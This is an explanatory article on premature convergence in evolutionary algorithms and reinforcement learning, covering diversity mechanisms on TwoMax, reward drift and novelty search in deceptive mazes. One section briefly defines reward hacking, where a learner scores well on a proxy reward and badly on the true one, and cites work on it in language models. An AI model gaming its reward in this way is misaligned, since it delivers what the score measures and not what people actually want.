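# Premature convergence under a wrong or changing reward

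## How a search settles too early, and why a wrong or moving reward makes it worse

A search has converged prematurely when it has stopped making progress although a better solution exists and another procedure could reach it. The term is standard in work on evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and improve it by copying, varying and selecting. Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, describes a population that collapses to copies or near-copies of one candidate before it has explored the search space properly. The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, apply the term to language models whose accuracy on mathematics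 problems climbs fast and then levels off. They call a plateau premature only if a different algorithm would have got past it. One run is therefore not enough to show that a search converged too early, because someone must also find a better solution.

Settling too early does more damage when the reward guiding the search is wrong, and still more when that reward is corrected later, because by then the learner may hardly ever try the alternatives that the corrected reward favours.

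### Basic terms

A policy is the rule or probability distribution a learner uses to choose its actions or answers. In the simplest case, it is a list of options with a probability π(a) for each option a. A population in an evolutionary algorithm can be described the same way, with each option's share of the population in place of its probability.

The true reward measures what somebody actually wants, but a learner seldom has access to it. The learner instead maximises a substitute called the proxy reward, or fitness in evolutionary algorithms. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) names two common sources of this proxy: human feedback, which may be noisy or inconsistent, and objectives that a designer writes by hand. Reward misspecification is a lasting difference between the proxy and the true reward. Reward drift is any change in the proxy during optimisation,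 whether from a correction, retraining or a changing environment.

A local optimum is a solution that beats all its neighbours without being the best overall. Which solutions count as neighbours depends on the moves available to the search. If a program flips one bit of a string at a time and keeps only improvements, it stops at any string that no single flip improves, even if flipping two bits would produce a much better one.

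Diversity is the degree to which the candidates in a population, or the answers a policy gives, differ from one another. For a policy the usual measure is the policy entropy,

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a),

where the sum runs over all options. It is zero when the policy always does the same thing and reaches its maximum, ln n, when n options are equally likely; for two options that is 0.693 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Entropy depends only on the probabilities and takes no account of how much the options differ in substance. Sudholt draws a related line between genotypic diversity, among the bit strings themselves, and phenotypic diversity, among the traits that the strings encode.

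To compare two distributions π and ρ over the same options, researchers use the KL divergence,

D(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a)/ρ(a)].

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions is zero only when they agree, and it is not symmetric. Training methods for language models often subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting model, the reference policy. Diversity collapse occurs when a policy or a population concentrates on a few solutions.

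### Three failures behind one flat curve

A learner may stop improving before it finds the best solution, even when its reward is sound, because its search has run out of alternatives to try. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports this in language-model agents that do research over 75 or more rounds of tool use. Their policy entropy dropped sharply while the task reward was still below the level they could eventually reach. In such long tasks, an early choice determines which entity the agent investigates and which source it trusts. A policy that always makes the same early choice therefore leaves whole branches of the search unexplored, and the natural remedy is to search more widely.

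In other cases the search works well but the score is wrong. The learner then does well by the proxy reward and badly by the true one, which is how *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) characterises reward hacking. More search does not fix this and can make it worse, because a more thorough search is better at finding whatever the proxy overrates. A wrong score does not always lead to a bad result, though. The same paper cites Skalse and colleagues' definition of a "hackable" proxy as one that ranks some policy strictly above another that is strictly better by the true reward, and adds that hackability alone is not enough to predict how the trained policy will perform. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents on faulty proxies and evaluated them on the true reward. In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy penalised acceleration too lightly, but the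 true reward did not drop.

A wrong reward can also make the search stall before it reaches the best answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a bad answer whose proxy reward is above the policy's starting average but below that of the best answer. A perfect maximiser would still choose the best answer, but a policy that learns by gradual adjustment may stall near the bad one, because moving towards it at first raises the average proxy reward. Checking only whether the proxy ranks the best answer first would miss this problem.

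Reward drift causes a third kind of failure when the score changes after the search has narrowed. Even if the new score is right, the policy was shaped by the old one and may give almost no probability to what the new one favours. Hu (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share*, describes this problem for a family of learning rules that multiply each option's weight by a factor based on its results. Under these rules, a weight that has become very small recovers only gradually, even if its option is now the best.

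### Two solutions whose scores change places

The smallest example has two solutions, each starting with probability one half. The first scores 1.0 and the second 0.8, but the second is better under the true reward. At each step, the learner multiplies each solution's probability by e raised to its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Because the scores differ by 0.2, each step multiplies the odds in favour of the first solution by e^0.2, or about 1.22. After 50 steps, the odds are e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, and the second solution has a probability of 0.0000454.

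Somebody then notices the error and swaps the scores. If the learner keeps updating both solutions at every step, the odds in favor of the first solution shrink as fast as they grew. The odds are even again after 50 more steps, and after another 50 the second solution is as dominant as the first one was. Because of the delay, the learner collects about 10 fewer points of reward in total than one that switches at once.

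Another learner has the same policy at the moment of the swap but updates only on what it samples. At each step it draws 8 solutions and shifts probability towards those that score above the average of the 8. A solution's advantage is its score minus that average. Nearly always, all 8 draws are the first solution. Its score has fallen from 1.0 to 0.8, which a person watching the average reward would notice, but all 8 draws score the same, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. The chance that a given step includes the second solution is about 8 × 0.0000454, or 0.00036, so the learner waits about 2,750 steps on average to draw it. It loses 0.2 points a step during that wait, or about 550 points in total, and drawing the second solution once only begins the recovery.

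How long the wrong score was in force makes a great difference to the second learner and a modest one to the first:

| Steps before the swap | Probability of the second solution | Policy entropy (nats) | Steps back to parity if both are updated | Average wait for a first sighting, 8 samples a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.119 | 0.365 | 10 | 1.6 steps |
| 25 | 0.0067 | 0.040 | 25 | 19 steps |
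| 50 | 0.0000454 | 0.0005 | 50 | about 2,750 steps |
| 100 | 0.000000002 | below 0.0000001 | 100 | about 61 million steps |

Recovery time grows in proportion to the time spent on the wrong score for the learner that updates everything, but exponentially for the learner that depends on samples. In theory, the second solution always remains possible, because a policy with the usual softmax output layer, which turns raw outputs into probabilities, gives every action a probability above zero (Lee and Ryu, 2025, *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*). But a probability of two in a billion is too small to help in practice.

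The updating rule in the example is simplified but not arbitrary. In online learning theory, it is known as Hedge, exponential weights or multiplicative weights. Jia and colleagues derive a rule of the same form for an idealised reinforcement-learning step, which multiplies the old probability by the exponential of a scaled advantage, but they warn that practical algorithms depart from it. According to *Game changing mutation*, Chastain and colleagues showed that multiplicative weights also correspond to sexual reproduction under weak selection, but did not show that the process converges.

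Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, tested a case similar to the swapped scores. Their learner played matching pennies, winning a point when it showed the same side of a coin as its opponent and losing one otherwise. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They measured regret, the gap between the learner's total and that of the best single action in hindsight. Hedge's regret stayed almost constant however long the game lasted. The regret of softmax policy gradient, the basis of many methods in deep reinforcement learning, grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Adding a third action that always lost made this growth linear, so the average regret per round no longer shrank with time.

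In this experiment both learners received the payoff of every action in every round, so a shortage of samples cannot explain the result. The explanation is in the update. Policy gradient changes the raw score y(a) of an action by

η π(a) [u(a) − ū],

where η is the step size, u(a) the action's payoff and ū the policy's average payoff. Hedge has no factor π(a). With that factor, an action that has become rare moves slowly however good its payoff now is. For a learner that samples, the factor reflects how seldom the action comes up, so the long wait in the two-solution example and the slow adaptation in matching pennies have a common source.

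### What diversity can and cannot do

The swap would have done far less harm if the learner had kept a little probability on the second solution. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) studied prediction when the best adviser changes over time. The Fixed Share algorithm, which came out of this work, adds one step to exponential weights. After each update, it takes a fraction α of the total weight and spreads it over the options. Each of n options then keeps a probability of at least α/n, as *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) notes. With α at 1%, the second solution in the example would never fall below 0.005, and the learner would wait at most about 25 steps on average to see it for the first time, instead of 2,750.

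The drawback is that the learner keeps using at least one draw in 200 on the solution it considers worse, for as long as nothing changes. More generally, Hu notes that too much mixing slows concentration on the best option in a stable environment, while too little leaves weight on outdated options in one that changes abruptly. Populations offer the same protection against change. Sudholt observes that a population with members on several peaks can easily find the best one again when the optimum moves from one peak to another.

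Variety cannot correct a wrong score. Before the swap, the scores in the example favored the first solution, and giving the second more probability would not have revealed the error. More variety is also not always better. A policy that always gave each solution a probability of one half would average 0.9 under either scoring, so it would gain nothing from the correction. Variety keeps an alternative available until better information arrives, but the learner still has to act on that information.

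Low diversity is poor evidence of failure, because successful learning also narrows a policy. In the example, the policy at step 50 has an entropy of 0.0005 nats and is almost exactly the best policy for the score it was given. Immediately after the swap, the same policy, with the same entropy, is almost the worst. Jia and colleagues note that, more generally, a high-entropy policy can produce varied but useless answers, and a low-entropy one can be confidently correct. To test whether more entropy early in training leads to a better result, they trained the language model Qwen3-8B three times, twice with an entropy bonus for the first 500 steps, and then continued all three runs for another 500 steps without a bonus. Both bonuses raised entropy, but neither raised the final plateau. The evidence is limited to temporary bonuses and a single training run per setting, but it counts against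 treating entropy as the cause of every stall.

*Long-MDR* uses a more careful diagnosis, counting a fall in entropy as a collapse only when it is sustained and the reward also plateaus. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training runs, describes such a case. Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled, but nothing crashed and the reward looked flat but acceptable. Further training only reinforced the narrowed policy. Even the combined test can't distinguish a collapsed policy from one that has found the best solution, since both show low entropy and a flat reward. Only a better result from a changed procedure can show that the policy had collapsed.

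The nine cases below show the three failures first in settings simple enough for proof or exact calculation, and later in language model training, where they occur together. The first case has a population whose fitness function is correct and fixed. Later cases introduce misleading rewards, changing rewards, and finally a policy that influences the data its own reward model is trained on.

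## A genetic algorithm facing two peaks

A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that breeds new candidates by combining old ones as well as by altering them. The candidates are usually strings of n bits. One generation of a standard version runs as follows:

1. The algorithm scores each of the N strings in its population with the fitness function.
2. It selects parents, favouring strings with higher scores. In tournament selection it draws s strings at random, keeps the best one, and repeats this until it has N parents.
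3. It crosses pairs of parents. Uniform crossover takes each bit of the child from one parent or the other with equal probability. One-point crossover takes everything before a random cut from one parent and everything after it from the other.
4. It mutates the children by flipping each bit with a small probability, usually 1/n, which makes one flip per child on average.
5. The children replace the old population.

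Most of the proofs below concern a simpler algorithm without crossover, the (μ+1) EA. It keeps a population of μ strings, and at each step it picks one at random and makes a mutated copy. If this child scores at least as well as the worst string in the population, it replaces that string. Theorists measure the algorithm's running time in fitness evaluations, one per child.

The test function, TwoMax, scores a string by the number of its ones or the number of its zeros, whichever is larger. With 30 bits, a string with 22 ones scores 22, and so does a string with 8 ones, because it has 22 zeros. The lowest score is 15, for strings with equal numbers of ones and zeros. From there the fitness rises in both directions to 30, at all ones and at all zeros. These two optima differ in every bit, so a mutation straight from one to the other has to flip all 30 bits at once, which happens about once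 in 2 × 10^44 children.

*Theoretical Analysis of Diversity Mechanisms for Global Exploration* (Friedrich, Oliveto and colleagues, 2008) compares several ways of preserving variety on a function of this shape. In its version, the all-ones string scores slightly higher than the all-zeros string, so a population that settles on all zeros has converged prematurely in the strict sense. In later work, researchers made the peaks equal and tested whether the population finds both, so a run can no longer succeed through an even chance of climbing the right peak. The results below are for equal peaks.

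### Selection and takeover time

Selection on its own makes a population uniform, because every extra copy of a good string replaces another string. How fast this happens depends on the selection pressure, which is how strongly selection favours better strings. In tournament selection, the pressure rises with the tournament size s. A common measure of this pressure is the takeover time, which Rudolph defines as the expected number of iterations, without mutation or crossover, until copies of the best string fill the population, starting from a single copy.

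The estimate for tournaments comes from Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*. Let Q be the share of strings that are not copies of the best. A tournament returns one of these inferior strings only if all s draws are inferior, so after one generation the expected share is Q^s, and after t generations it is Q raised to the power s^t. The share starts at 1 − 1/N, and Goldberg and Deb count the takeover as complete when it has fallen to 1/N. Solving for t gives, for large N,

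t* = (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s.

For N = 100 and s = 2 this is (4.605 + 1.527) / 0.693, or about 9 generations. Tournaments of 16 reduce it to about 2 generations. A bigger population adds little time, since even a million strings would need only 24 generations with tournaments of two. The selection scheme matters far more. If the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to fitness, and fitness values are spread evenly from zero to the maximum, Goldberg and Deb's formula gives about 460 generations for N = 100.

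The (μ+1) EA picks parents without regard to fitness, so Sudholt calls its selection pressure quite low. But discarding the worst string is also selection. Goldberg and Deb analysed Genitor, which also replaces only the worst string. They found that even when parents are chosen without bias, the best string's share grows by a factor of at least e (about 2.7) for every N births, compared with 2 for tournaments of two. They blamed premature convergence on growth rates like Genitor's, and suspected that this was why Genitor's author had turned to large populations and to several populations at once.

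Some designers instead choose worse strings as parents more often than better ones. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues, 2021) reports proofs and experiments in which this inverse selection beats uniform selection on functions where a population is essential, even when the uniform version is allowed to restart.

The takeover formula describes copying but not the search for better strings, and it uses expected values, so it ignores the effects of chance. A population of 100 that holds tournaments of two makes 200 draws per generation. If each draw is equally likely to pick any string, the best string has a 13% chance (0.99^200) of never being drawn. Goldberg and Deb point out that a bit with a small effect on fitness can also spread at the wrong value because it happens to be in a string that is good for other reasons. Mutation may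 correct it later, but the wait grows exponentially with the number of bits that have to change together.

### Genetic drift

Genetic drift is change in a population due to chance alone, and it continues even when all strings are equally good. If the algorithm makes N independent draws from N equally good strings, any given string has a probability of (1 − 1/N)^N, about 37%, of leaving no copy. Selection can't bring a lost string back, so eventually the whole population consists of copies of one string.

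Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, measured how long drift takes to make a population uniform. They gave every string the same fitness, switched off mutation and crossover, and ran selection until all strings were identical. With 100-bit strings and independent draws, populations of 100, 200 and 400 became uniform after an average of 205, 394 and 818 generations, over 100 runs each. Drift time grows roughly in proportion to the population, whereas takeover time grows with its logarithm. Going from 100 strings to 400 quadruples drift time but adds only two or three generations to takeover time for tournaments of two.

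The noise comes from the sampling, so a designer can reduce it by changing the sampling method. Gulayeva and colleagues also tested stochastic universal sampling, which replaces the N separate draws with N evenly spaced markers and one random offset. Equally fit strings then get exactly one copy each, and none of the populations in these runs had become uniform when the experiment stopped at 100,000 generations. Larger tournaments did not speed up drift when strings went back into the pool after each tournament, because the winner among equally fit strings is arbitrary.

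On TwoMax, the two slopes offer similar scores early in a run, so chance can determine which one gains more of the population. Once one slope is ahead, selection removes the individuals on the other.

### Which mechanisms keep both peaks

The theorems describe how running time grows with the string length n. O(n log n) means growth no faster than a constant times n log n, Ω means growth at least that fast, and Θ means both. A quantity that is o(1) tends to zero as n grows, and μ = o(√n) means that μ grows more slowly than √n. For comparison, a hill climber that keeps one string and mutates it reaches one of the two peaks in Θ(n log n) steps.

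| Mechanism added to the (μ+1) EA | Population size | Chance of finding both peaks | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | μ = o(n/log n) | o(1) within n^(n−1) steps | Ω(n^n) |
| No duplicate strings | μ = o(√n) | o(1) within n^(n−2) steps | Ω(n^(n−1)) |
| No duplicate fitness values | at most polynomial in n | o(1) within 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0 | 2^Ω(n) |
| Deterministic crowding | at most polynomial in n | at least 1 − 2^(1−μ) | O(μn log n) until every string is on a peak |
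| Fitness sharing between strings | μ ≥ 3 | 1 | O(μn log n) |
| Fitness sharing between populations | μ ≥ 2 | 1 | O(μn log n) |
| Clearing with radius n/2 and κ winners per niche | μ ≥ κn²/4, at most polynomial in n | 1 | O(μn log n) |

The plain algorithm almost always ends on one peak. Sudholt's explanation starts when the algorithm finds its first optimum, say all zeros. Each time it picks that string as the parent, it has about a 37% chance of producing an exact copy, and each copy makes the next more likely. A string one bit short of the other peak needs one particular flip to reach it. In a small population, copies of all zeros replace that string before the flip happens.

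Banning duplicate strings hardly changes this. The all-zeros string has n neighbours that differ from it in one bit, each scoring n − 1. These distinct strings are all on the same hill, and they can fill the population just as well as exact copies.

A seemingly stricter rule, banning duplicate fitness values, also fails. A new child replaces any existing string with the same score, whichever slope that string is on. Suppose n = 30 and the population already contains the all-zeros string. A parent with 28 zeros can produce a child that scores 27 by flipping any one of those zeros, while a parent climbing the ones slope with 26 ones can do so only by flipping one of its 4 zeros. The slope that reached its summit first thus produces more replacements at each score and displaces the other slope's strings. The two optima have the same score, so the population can never hold both. The theorem therefore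 also counts a success if the population and its newest child together contain both.

Deterministic crowding makes each child compete only with its own parent. The population then consists of μ separate hill climbers, and each ends on either peak with probability one half. The population misses a peak only if every climber ends on the other one, so with μ = 10 the chance of holding both peaks is 99.8%.

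Fitness sharing lowers a string's score when similar strings surround it. The shared fitness is

f(x) / Σ sh(x, y), with sh(x, y) = max{0, 1 − 2d(x, y)/n},

where d(x, y) is the difference in the number of ones and the sum runs over the whole population, including x itself. Take two copies of all zeros and one string with 20 ones, again with n = 30. Each copy has a shared fitness of 30/2 = 15. The lone string is too far away to share with them and keeps its 20, so one of the copies goes.

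With only two strings, the discount can come too late. If one string has 8 ones (fitness 22) and the other has 16 (fitness 16), they are on different slopes but are still similar. When the fitter string is copied, each copy has a shared fitness of about 8.9, compared with 8.3 for the other string, so the other string drops out. The probability that both strings end on the same peak exceeds one half by a constant margin, and from there the expected time to find the other peak is Ω(n^(n/2)). With three or more strings, the method works even if all of them start on one slope. They climb it together until the top is so crowded with high-scoring strings that the discount drives one of them back down, across the valley and up the other side.

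This success depends on producing one child at a time. With two strings and two children per generation, the algorithm reaches a state with both strings on the same peak with probability 1 − o(1). Friedrich and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing whole populations and keeping the subset with the highest total shared fitness. This requires checking μ + 1 subsets for μ parents and one child, but would require checking about 138 billion for 20 parents and 20 children.

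Clearing divides the population into niches, groups of strings within a set distance σ of a winner. The best κ strings in each niche keep their fitness, and the rest have theirs set to zero. Selection can't distinguish between the cleared strings, so they drift at random, and since almost any mutation of a string near the summit leads away from it, they move towards the other slope. The winners keep producing children close to themselves, which slows this movement, and the proof needs a large population to dilute that effect. At n = 100 and κ = 1, the proof's condition requires 2,500 strings, whereas fitness sharing needs three. Both methods have the bound O(μn log n), but μ is much larger for clearing. However, clearing still works when the two slopes differ in steepness, whereas the analysis of sharing depends on the exact fitness values.

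The successful methods let a string on one slope survive without outscoring the strings on the other. Under the duplicate bans, strings on the two slopes still compete with each other, and the bans only restrict which strings may take part. *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (2016) found in experiments that crowding, sharing and clearing kept strings near both peaks, while the basic algorithm and duplicate removal settled on one.

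Physical separation can give the same protection. Sudholt describes a function, LOLZ, on which leading ones and leading zeros earn the same score at first, but the reward for zeros stops at a fixed number. A population that has gathered many zeros by then has to flip all of them at once to escape. The function repeats this over b blocks, so a run that settles on ones or zeros at random in each block gets all of them right with probability 2^(−b), about one in a thousand for ten blocks. For suitable settings, a single population and a set of independent runs both need exponential time with high probability. Separate populations that occasionally exchange strings find the optimum in O(n²) generations, because those with leading ones take over those stuck on zeros. The exchange has to be rare, because leading zeros can spread just as easily if it happens before the scores diverge.

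### When variety helps crossover

The theorems on TwoMax leave out crossover with good reason, since crossing all ones with all zeros bit by bit gives a child with about n/2 ones, at the bottom of the valley. *Evolutionary Landscape and Management of Population Diversity* (Bhattacharya, 2015) makes the general point that parents near different peaks tend to have children between them, which makes crossover less useful for refining either solution.

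On other functions, crossover needs varied parents. Jump_k rewards additional ones until only k are missing, then gives low scores to all strings closer to the optimum except the all-ones string itself. An algorithm that only mutates must flip the k missing bits at once, which takes Θ(n^k) steps. Crossover can't supply the missing ones if the parents are identical. If the parents are missing ones in entirely different places, they differ in 2k positions, and a child inherits the one in every position with probability 4^(−k). For n = 100 and k = 4, that probability is 1 in 256, while mutation alone takes on the order of 100 million steps.

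Early proofs of the shortcut assumed unrealistically rare crossover, because nobody could show that crossover wouldn't destroy the variety it relied on. In *A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump_k*, Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024) tracked the number of differing bits, summed over all pairs of strings, and proved that it settles close to its maximum for a variant of the algorithm. Their runtime bound is O(μn log k + 4^k/p_c), where p_c is the probability of crossover. It requires p_c to be at most of order 1/k and μ to be at least of order kn. For any fixed gap width k and a population of order n, the bound is about n² steps, a large improvement on n^k. They describe the result as a partial solution to a problem open for more than 20 years.

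*Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) studies an algorithm designed to alternate between building variety and making progress. It runs with a population of two bit strings on LeadingOnes, which counts the ones before the first zero. The algorithm first makes the two strings differ in nearly all the bits it has yet to settle, then uses crossover to exploit the differences, and rebuilds them when they run out. Exploitation takes O(λn) steps in total and rebuilding takes O(n² log n/√λ), where λ is a parameter of the algorithm. Choosing λ to make these bounds equal gives a total of O(n^(5/3) (log n)^(2/3)), which is below the order of n² steps that simple mutation-only hill climbers need on this function.

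On other problems, the gain from crossover ranges from a constant factor to exponential. On OneMax, which counts the ones in a string, Sudholt reports that crossover halves the running time compared with the best mutation-only method if ties go to the string with fewer duplicates. If the algorithm breaks ties at random, the speed-up is only 4/3. The gain is much larger when the task is to give every vertex of a binary tree the same colour, with two colours available. Mutation alone needs 2^Ω(n) steps because it can get stuck when two large subtrees have different colours. With crossover and fitness sharing, a population of two strings needs O(n³) steps. Sharing drives the two strings to become opposites, and crossover can then swap a whole subtree.

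### When a diversity mechanism slows the search

Too much protection from competition can prevent any improvement. Probabilistic crowding also has a child compete with its parent, but it picks the winner at random with probability proportional to fitness. On TwoMax with 100 bits, a child scoring 71 beats a parent scoring 70 only 50.4% of the time. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2022), in *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation*, report that the method gets no significantly closer to either peak than random search, even in exponential time and with any population size. Making the better string much more likely to win fixes this, and the method then behaves almost like deterministic crowding.

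Restricted tournament selection, the main subject of Covantes Osuna and Sudholt's paper, has a milder drawback. Each child competes with the most similar of w strings that the algorithm draws from the population. If w is too small, all w strings may come from the other slope, and one slope can take over. If the algorithm draws with replacement, their guarantee requires w ≥ 2.5μ ln n, which is about 115 draws for a population of μ = 10 strings of n = 100 bits. Without replacement, w = μ is enough.

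Drawing without replacement also prevents takeover better when w is small, but it makes successful runs slower. One slope typically shrinks to a single string. To progress on that slope, the algorithm must select that string as the parent, with probability 1/μ, and then include it among the w competitors, with probability w/μ. Otherwise the improved child is compared with a fitter string from the other slope and is discarded. Under certain assumptions, the climb then takes on the order of (μ²/w) n log n steps, which is μ/w times the bound for large windows with replacement. Clearing had a similar drawback in the 2016 experiments. It stayed near both peaks but converged so slowly that it reached neither exactly.

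### The limits of the theorems

TwoMax is convenient for proofs but doesn't represent practical problems well. *Empirical analysis of diversity-preserving mechanisms on example landscapes for multimodal optimisation* (2018) observes that most experiments use problems with real-valued parameters, which the theory can't handle, while theorists study TwoMax. The successful settings also depend on knowledge that a practitioner would lack. A sharing or clearing radius of n/2 works because it is just large enough to separate the two slopes, and fitness sharing has been proved to work only when it measures distance by the number of ones, which also determines the fitness. Results about growing n also don't give a failure rate for 30-bit strings.

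A good result on one function does not guarantee a good result on another. Deterministic crowding is reliable on TwoMax, but its best proven upper bound on Jump_k contains the factor e^(5k) 2^k, compared with 4^k for selecting strings by their total distance from one another. The true gap may be smaller, since both figures come from upper bounds.

The theorems also assume that the fitness function is correct and never changes. With equal peaks, holding both is useful by definition. The proofs do not cover misleading scores along the way. Deterministic crowding rejects every child that scores below its parent, so if the path to the best string runs through a long stretch of wrongly low scores, all μ lineages stop at the edge of that stretch.

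## A robot in a maze whose reward points into a dead end

A few walls can make scores misleadingly low along part of the correct route through a maze. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, evolved controllers for a simulated robot that had to drive through a maze to a goal. Each controller's fitness was how close the robot was to the goal when time ran out. Some dead ends are close to the goal in a straight line. A controller that drives the robot into one of them outscores a controller that gets it halfway along the correct route, because that route passes through places farther from the goal.

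The true reward is for reaching the goal, and the proxy is closeness to it. The proxy is highest at the goal, as it should be, but it ranks the places on the way incorrectly.

An objective is deceptive when pursuing higher scores on it leads a search away from the goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve it in a reasonable time. This is looser than Goldberg's original 1987 definition, which requires that small, high-scoring pieces of a solution do not combine into the best one. Researchers have disagreed about how much deception matters. Lehman and Stanley cite Whitley, who concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging, and others who thought the field overrated it.

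### Rewarding what is new

Novelty search replaces the fitness function in selection with a reward for behaving differently from earlier controllers, whether or not the robot ends up nearer the goal. The user has to define behaviour. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the robot's final position, so two controllers that reach the same point by different routes count as having the same behaviour.

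For each new controller x, the algorithm looks for the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. The novelty of x is its average distance from them,

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i),

where μ_1 to μ_k are the k neighbours. The maze runs used k = 15, but three neighbours are enough to show the effect. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 2. Another that stops in an empty corridor far from the goal, at distances of 20, 25 and 30, has a novelty of 25 and is much more likely to become a parent. Once its descendants have filled the corridor, stopping there earns little, and only robots that get beyond it score well.

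The archive keeps a region from counting as new again as soon as the population has left it. A controller enters the archive permanently if its novelty exceeds a threshold, which started at 3.0 in the maze runs. The threshold fell by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry and rose by 20% whenever more than four controllers entered within that many evaluations. A random 0.1% of controllers could also enter.

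Novelty search still compares every robot's final position with the goal so that it can stop when a robot succeeds. It therefore needs a correct test of success, but not a score that correctly measures progress toward the goal.

### Results in two mazes

The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that show the direction of the goal. A neural network uses their readings to steer and drive the robot, which has 400 time steps to come within five units of the goal. The search looks for a network that can drive the route, which is harder than finding the route on a map.

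Lehman and Stanley evolved these networks with NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that starts with small networks and adds nodes and connections. NEAT applies fitness sharing between networks of similar structure, so even the fitness-based runs had some protection against losing variety. Each run had a population of 250 and a limit of 250,000 evaluations. The settings differed only in whether a controller's reward was its fitness, its novelty or a random number.

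| Maze | Reward | Successful runs | Average evaluations to a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Fitness | 40 of 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Random | 21 of 40 | not given |
| Hard | Fitness | 3 of 40 | not given |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 of 40 | 35,109 (successful runs) |
| Hard | Random | 4 of 40 | not given |

In the hard maze, where the right route leads through areas of much lower fitness, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Random selection, which removes selection pressure altogether, solved the hard maze only four times, so novelty search does more than weaken selection. Results varied widely between runs. In the medium maze, the standard deviation for novelty search was 20,447 evaluations, which was larger than the average.

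A maze might suit novelty search especially well, so Lehman and Stanley also tried a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its only sensors were a contact switch in each foot. Distance is a poor guide at the start, because falling forwards gains some distance while an early attempt at swinging the legs may gain none. They defined the robot's behaviour as the position of its centre of mass after each second. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. The best walkers covered 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. More than 40% of the fitness-based runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

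### The limits of novelty search

The maze's outer walls contributed to these results. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, a robot could drive off into endless empty space, where each slightly different direction led to a new stopping place. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in only 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in only 2 of 100, a difference that was not significant.

This failure fits a hypothesis by Doncieux and colleagues, cited in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024), that novelty search samples the space of behaviours evenly in the long run. If so, the share of attempts that end inside the maze must shrink as the reachable area outside it grows.

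The choice of behaviour description also matters, but the search worked with both detailed and coarse ones. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, giving a description of 400 numbers, performance did not drop significantly, even though so much detail could have swamped the search with trivial differences. For the coarse descriptions, they laid grids over the maze and treated all stopping places in a square as the same. With the worst grid, which distinguished only 16 behaviours, the search still found solutions but needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times the usual number.

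Of the descriptions of behaviour tested, only the fitness value seriously hurt novelty search. The search then rewarded new distances from the goal, and it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. All places equally far from the goal counted as the same behaviour, so once a robot had stopped in a dead end 50 units from the goal, a robot at the same distance on the right route was no longer new. This was still better than ordinary fitness-based search, for which the paper reports three successes in one place and four in another. A description is useful if it separates the right route from the dead ends, and choosing one takes some knowledge of the task. Position is an easy choice for a robot in a maze. Lehman and Stanley name pattern classification as a task where behaviour has no natural limits of this kind.

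Novelty search also doesn't select for quality. Once it has found a solution, it rewards a faster or more exact one only if that one also looks new. Lehman and Stanley suggest refining the results with an ordinary fitness function or rewarding novelty and fitness together. In a 2009 study they cite, Mouret tried rewarding both in the same maze. Novelty alone reached solutions fastest, but the combination found more exact ones. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is generally better than pursuing an objective.

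### Keeping the best solution of each kind

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of solutions that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. Its most popular algorithm is MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail. The user chooses a few features, such as the height and weight of a robot design, and divides each into intervals. The result is a grid in which every cell stores at most one solution. After filling some cells with random solutions, the algorithm repeats the same cycle:

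1. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the solution there.
2. It measures the features and the score of the copy.
3. It places the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a solution with a lower score. Otherwise it discards the copy.

A tall, heavy robot competes only with other tall, heavy robots. If the cells were defined by where a robot stops in the maze, the algorithm would keep a controller that got halfway along the right route, even if many others scored higher in the dead ends. Unlike novelty search, it would replace that controller with any other in the same cell that scored higher.

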